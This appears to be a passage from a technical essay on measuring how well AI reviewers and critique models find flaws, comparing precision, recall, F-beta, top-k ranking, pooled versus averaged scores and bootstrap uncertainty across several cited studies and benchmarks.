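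The rule also explains why a reviewer should leave out some true findings. Trębacz and colleagues mention a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook. The finding is certain to be correct, but fixing the typo isn't worth the time it takes to read about it.

OpenAI argues that precision matters more than recall for a reviewer that people use every day, because people stop using tools that are slow or noisy. It accepted somewhat lower recall to get higher precision. F-beta doesn't account for whether people keep using a reviewer, and even one that finds 80% of the bugs in a test is no help to a programmer who has switched it off. When OpenAI's reviewer comments on a code change, the author changes the code in response 52.7% of the time. This suggests that people read the comments, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer leaves unreported.

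Trębacz and colleagues take the opposite view of the automated checks that score a model's code during training. No programmer has to read these checks' findings, so a false alarm does much less harm, and the checks can be over-sensitive as long as they catch as many mistakes as possible. They also warn against using one reviewer for both jobs, because a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may become too cautious. They base this on experience with the product and don't report an experiment that varied precision and recall in training.

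### Training on inaccurate and incomplete critiques

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on video descriptions. Trained experts criticised AI-written descriptions, and a model revised each description as the critique directed. The team then trained an open model, Qwen3-VL, on the original descriptions, the critiques and the revisions. They also had language models damage the critiques in one way at a time, and trained on each damaged set to see how much worse the result was.

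| Critiques used in training | Picking the better description | Writing descriptions | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 89.8% | 18.2 | 41.7 |
| Before a second person checked them | 73.1% | 14.8 | 35.7 |
| Stated the error but not the fix | 67.2% | 13.4 | 32.9 |
| Incomplete: a needed correction removed | 56.6% | 12.5 | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate: a false point added or substituted | 47.1% | 12.1 | 21.9 |

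Guessing would pick the better description half the time. The other two columns measure how closely the model's text resembled the experts' reference text.

Both kinds of damage were severe, and false points did more harm than missing ones on all three tasks. The two conditions overlap, though, so this result doesn't clearly contradict the idea that training can favour recall. Some of the inaccurate critiques had a false point in place of a correct one, so they were also missing a correction. And when an original critique had only one point, the instructions for making it incomplete were to replace that point with a false statement that the description was accurate and needed no edits. The incomplete set therefore also taught the model some falsehoods.

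Another difference is that Cen and colleagues trained the model to write critiques like these, so it learned the false points directly. A false alarm from an automated check, by contrast, only lowers a good program's score, and training on many programs may average out such alarms if they are rare and random. Training can probably tolerate false findings much better as noise in a score than as examples to imitate.

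### Comparing critiques of equal length

B had more chances to match a reference flaw because it listed ten findings and A listed four. Experimenters can remove this advantage by asking overseers to list their most important findings first and comparing only the first few. Suppose B's matches are at positions 1, 2, 5 and 9. Its first four findings contain two matches, so its recall is 0.40, compared with 0.60 for A, and its precision is 0.50, compared with 0.75. B needs five findings to equal A's recall and nine to exceed it.

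This comparison also tests how well an overseer ranks its findings. If B listed all four of its matches first, its recall after four findings would be 0.80. In a random order, it would average 0.32. An overseer who notices everything but can't tell what matters will score badly, which is fair if the reader will stop after four findings. If the reader will go through all ten, the order hardly matters and it is better to score the full critique.

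An incomplete list can mislead here too. If B's third and fourth findings are two of its unlisted bugs, all four of its top findings are real, and a programmer who stopped reading there would have learned of more bugs than A reported.

*FLAWS* uses this method on its planted errors in scientific papers. Each model returns up to ten excerpts, ranked by importance. No excerpt may be longer than the longest one listed for the error in that paper, which stops a model from marking the whole paper. The score is the share of papers in which one of the first k excerpts contains the error.

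| Model | First 1 | First 3 | First 6 | First 10 | Average number of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

Grok 4 is ahead of DeepSeek on the first excerpt, level with it after three and almost 12 points behind after ten. A reviewer with time to check one passage should use Grok, and a reviewer with time for ten should use DeepSeek. (These are models from 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better.)

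The last column shows that limiting critiques to ten excerpts doesn't make them equally long, which is a weakness of the method. Grok usually stopped after four or five excerpts, although the prompt allowed more, so its score for ten excerpts is based on about five. The comparison is fair only up to the length of the shorter critique. Beyond that, it again favors the overseer who gave more excerpts.

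To get one ranking, *FLAWS* estimates each model's ability at every k from 1 to 10 and averages the ten estimates. The estimates account for GPT 5 and Gemini having planted the errors, and they exclude cases where a model was looking for its own. DeepSeek comes second and Grok third. Averaging over k gives equal weight to a reader who checks one excerpt and a reader who checks ten, which is as much a choice of weights as picking a beta.

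Yang and colleagues likewise treat k as a limit on a programmer's attention. Here are some of their results on bugs that human reviewers caught before a code change went into the main program.

| Model | First 1 | First 3 | First 5 | First 10 | Average number of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3% | 71.2% | 79.6% | 86.0% | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 65.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% | 2.7 |
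| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.7% | 65.7% | 2.7 |

Opus 5 leads however many findings are read, so a team can choose it without knowing how many its programmers will read. But its lead over Sonnet 5 grows from half a point after the first finding to 20 points after ten, so most of the advantage comes from reporting more findings. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 wrote equally long reviews, and their order reverses between the first finding and the third.

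The agents ranked their findings well, placing 89% of the bugs they found among their first three findings. Yang and colleagues therefore tried asking the agents for more findings, sorted by severity, which raised performance by up to 5.8 points and cost about 10% more. If an overseer ranks well, a longer list adds little work because the reader can stop early.

### Comparing whole curves

Most overseers can be set to report more or fewer findings, so a single pair of precision and recall scores describes an overseer at only one setting. A and B might be equally skilled, with B set to report more doubtful findings. To separate skill from setting, experimenters can test each protocol at several settings and plot precision against recall. If one curve lies above the other throughout, its protocol is better for every user. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much recall the user wants.

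McAleese and colleagues drew a curve of this kind for CriticGPT by varying the length of its critiques. Trębacz and colleagues drew theirs by varying the instructions, from reporting only critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. The newer GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 also had access to the whole project.

Combining repeated runs is another way to trade precision against recall. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and Muse Spark 1.3 five times, then varied the number of runs in which a finding had to appear to count. Recall rose to 26.7% when they kept every finding from any Muse Spark run, and precision rose to 10.5% when they kept only the findings that all ten Luna runs reported. Both figures beat the best scores in the study's main comparison of single runs, where neither model came first. A table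 of single runs therefore partly reflects how much each model reports by default.

### Which model leads in PROBE

That table has a different leader depending on the column.

| Model and reasoning effort | Cost | Findings | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | $1,185 | 8,285 | 10.2% | 20.8% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, highest | $131 | 6,636 | 10.1% | 17.3% | 7.1% |
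| Muse Spark 1.3, high | $164 | 8,372 | 7.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, high | $120 | 6,029 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | $73 | 5,019 | 10.5% | 15.2% | 8.1% |

Sol leads on recall, and DeepSeek leads on precision and F1. Sol overtakes DeepSeek when beta, the weight the F-score gives to recall relative to precision, reaches about 1.2. On F2, Sol scores 14.6% and DeepSeek 12.9%.

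Adding up the weighted errors gives a very different answer. Sol found about 138 more of the listed bugs than DeepSeek and made about 3,100 more unmatched findings. If all of those were false, finding a bug would have to be worth more than 22 false findings for Sol's report to be better. A beta of 1.2 weighs a missed bug at only about one and a half unmatched findings. F-beta is a poor guide to what a reader would prefer here, because with precision this low, unmatched findings dominate the score. But most of them are real bugs that the list lacks, so the threshold of 22 is much too high.

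Across configurations, recall rose almost linearly with the number of findings (a correlation of 0.94), while precision hardly changed. Ranking configurations by recall therefore mostly ranks them by how many findings they produced. Some configurations happened to produce nearly equal numbers of findings, so they can be compared more fairly.

| Findings | Higher recall | Lower recall |
|---|---|---|
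| About 5,020 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 15.2% | GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort, 13.0% |
| About 6,650 | GPT-5.6 Luna at highest effort, 17.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, 16.9% |
| About 8,300 | GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, 20.8% | Muse Spark 1.3, 15.9% |

Sol's lead over Muse Spark can't be due to length, since Muse Spark reported slightly more. Its lead over DeepSeek might be.

### Two reviewers with similar scores

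A combined score also doesn't show which flaws a reviewer found. Song had several models review the same 30 artifacts, each containing five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the artifacts, reviewed them in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 reviewed them too. Neither model saw the requests that had produced the artifacts. Claude's average F1 was 28.6% and GPT-5.4's was 32.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

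Claude and GPT-5.4 found rather different errors, however. In the first run, Claude matched 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, with 35 in common, so together they matched 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together matched 64 (42.7%). A second Claude review therefore added only eight errors to the first, while a GPT-5.4 review added 29. The 14-point difference between the two combined match rates has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0.

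On the 29 artifacts where no review had failed, the mixed pair matched 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, a difference that was not significant. The result therefore doesn't establish that reviewers should differ from each other. GPT-5.4 may simply have found more errors than Claude did.

The comparison of pairs also measures only recall. Each review in a pair adds its own false findings, and GPT-5.4 had higher recall but lower precision than Claude (27.5% against 31.5%), so the mixed pair probably gave the reader more false findings to dismiss. Whether the 21 extra errors it found were worth that again depends on v and c.

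### Averaging scores over several outputs

Song's averages depend on what the test contained, which was ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts.

| Material | F1 of Claude | F1 of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 29.8% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 40.7% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 25.8% |
| Average | 28.6% | 32.1% |

If half of the artifacts had been code and a quarter each of the other two kinds, the two reviewers would have been almost equal. With a larger share of code, Claude would have scored higher. The mixture should match what the overseer will review in practice, but that is often unknown. Litvak wanted to weight his planted errors by how often each kind occurs in published papers, but nobody has measured that.

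Experimenters must also decide whether to score each output and average the scores, or pool the counts from all outputs and calculate one score. Averaging gives every output the same weight. Pooling gives every flaw the same weight in recall and every finding the same weight in precision, so outputs with many flaws or long critiques affect the score most.

Pooling all the bugs can rank overseers differently from averaging recall across projects. Paina and colleagues pool the bugs from their 20 projects, which gives GLM 5.3 Flash a recall of 15.8% and DeepSeek 15.2%. Averaging the recall for each project gives 21.4% for GLM and 23.1% for DeepSeek. Both averages are higher than the pooled figures because the models did worst on sqlglot, which has 512 of the 2,457 bugs but counts as only one project in 20. Averaging also means that one bug in a small project can count more than dozens in a large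 one. About half of DeepSeek's lead comes from jsonschema, which has six listed bugs, of which DeepSeek found five and GLM found four.

Pooling better estimates what share of all known bugs an overseer would catch, while averaging better estimates how the overseer would do on a typical project, as long as no project has so few flaws that its score is mostly luck. In Song's test every artifact had five errors, so the two methods give the same recall if each artifact has the same number of reviews. They can still give different precision, because some reviews contained more findings than others.

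### Failed sessions and outputs without flaws

Fourteen of Song's 540 reviews by models other than Claude failed. Five timed out or crashed, and nine returned output that the scoring script couldn't read. Song left all fourteen out of the main results, but also reported results that count them as reviews with no findings.

| Reviewer | F1 without failed reviews | F1 with failures scored as zero |
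|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shown only the artifact | 27.0% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, also shown the request | 26.8% | 26.8% |

The smaller model leads very slightly when failed reviews are excluded and trails by two points when they count as zero, because it had eight of the 14 failures. Excluding failures measures the quality of completed reviews. Counting them as zero is closer to what a user experiences if a failed review leaves the program unchecked. If the user can simply run the review again, a failure wastes only a little time and money, so the score without failures is more useful, along with the failure rate.

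Recall is undefined for an output without flaws, because it is zero divided by zero. Suppose protocols A and B also review a second program, which has no flaws. A reports nothing, and B reports three false findings.

| Treatment of the second program | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Pool the counts from both programs | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Average, with 1 for reporting nothing and 0 for any finding | 0.83 | 0.27 |

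Leaving out the program hides B's false findings. Averaging gives A as much credit for staying silent once as for perfectly reviewing a program full of bugs, and it penalizes one false finding as heavily as thirty. Pooling seems the most reasonable of the three, though it gives A no credit for its silence. Reporting such programs separately, with the average number of false findings per program, is clearer.

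Flawless outputs matter because they, or at least outputs with nothing worth reporting, may be common in use. OpenAI's reviewer comments on only 36% of the code changes that Codex writes entirely by itself. If nine programs in ten had no flaws and B made three false findings on each of those, its precision would fall from 0.40 to 4/37, or 0.11, while its recall stayed at 0.80. Song's test can't detect this drop because every program in it has a bug.

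### How certain a ranking is

Protocols A and B differ on one reference flaw, which is almost no evidence about which protocol finds more. If they were equally good, each flaw that only one of them found would be equally likely to have been found by A or B. B would have to find six flaws that A missed, and miss none that A found, before the probability of such a one-sided result fell below 5%. This calculation assumes that the flaws are independent, and flaws in the same program usually aren't. For example, an overseer who understands how a program reads its input may find three related bugs at once.

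For this reason, experimenters usually estimate uncertainty by resampling whole outputs. In a bootstrap, a computer draws as many outputs as the test contained, at random and with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. Pereira and colleagues resampled code changes, keeping all the comments on a change together. Zubeldia and colleagues drew 2,000 samples of papers. They used the same samples for both reviewers in a comparison, which removes the uncertainty that comes from some papers being harder than others. They called a difference significant if the chance that it would change sign was below 5%.

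Resampling outputs doesn't capture the variation between runs, which can be larger than the differences researchers are looking for. Song ran Claude three times in a fresh session on the same 30 artifacts, and the average F1 scores were 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7%. An earlier report by Song used only the first of these runs and found a clear advantage for fresh-session reviews over reviews in the original session (p = 0.008). When all the usable runs are averaged for each artifact, the difference is 1.5 points and no longer significant.

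Results in PROBE varied less between runs, probably because each run covers 20 whole projects. Over ten runs of Luna, the standard deviation was about half a percentage point for recall and about a third of a point for precision. Sol's 5.6-point lead over DeepSeek on recall is far too large to be explained by this variation. DeepSeek leads on F1 by 0.3 points, and each of the two configurations ran only once, so another run could easily put Sol first.
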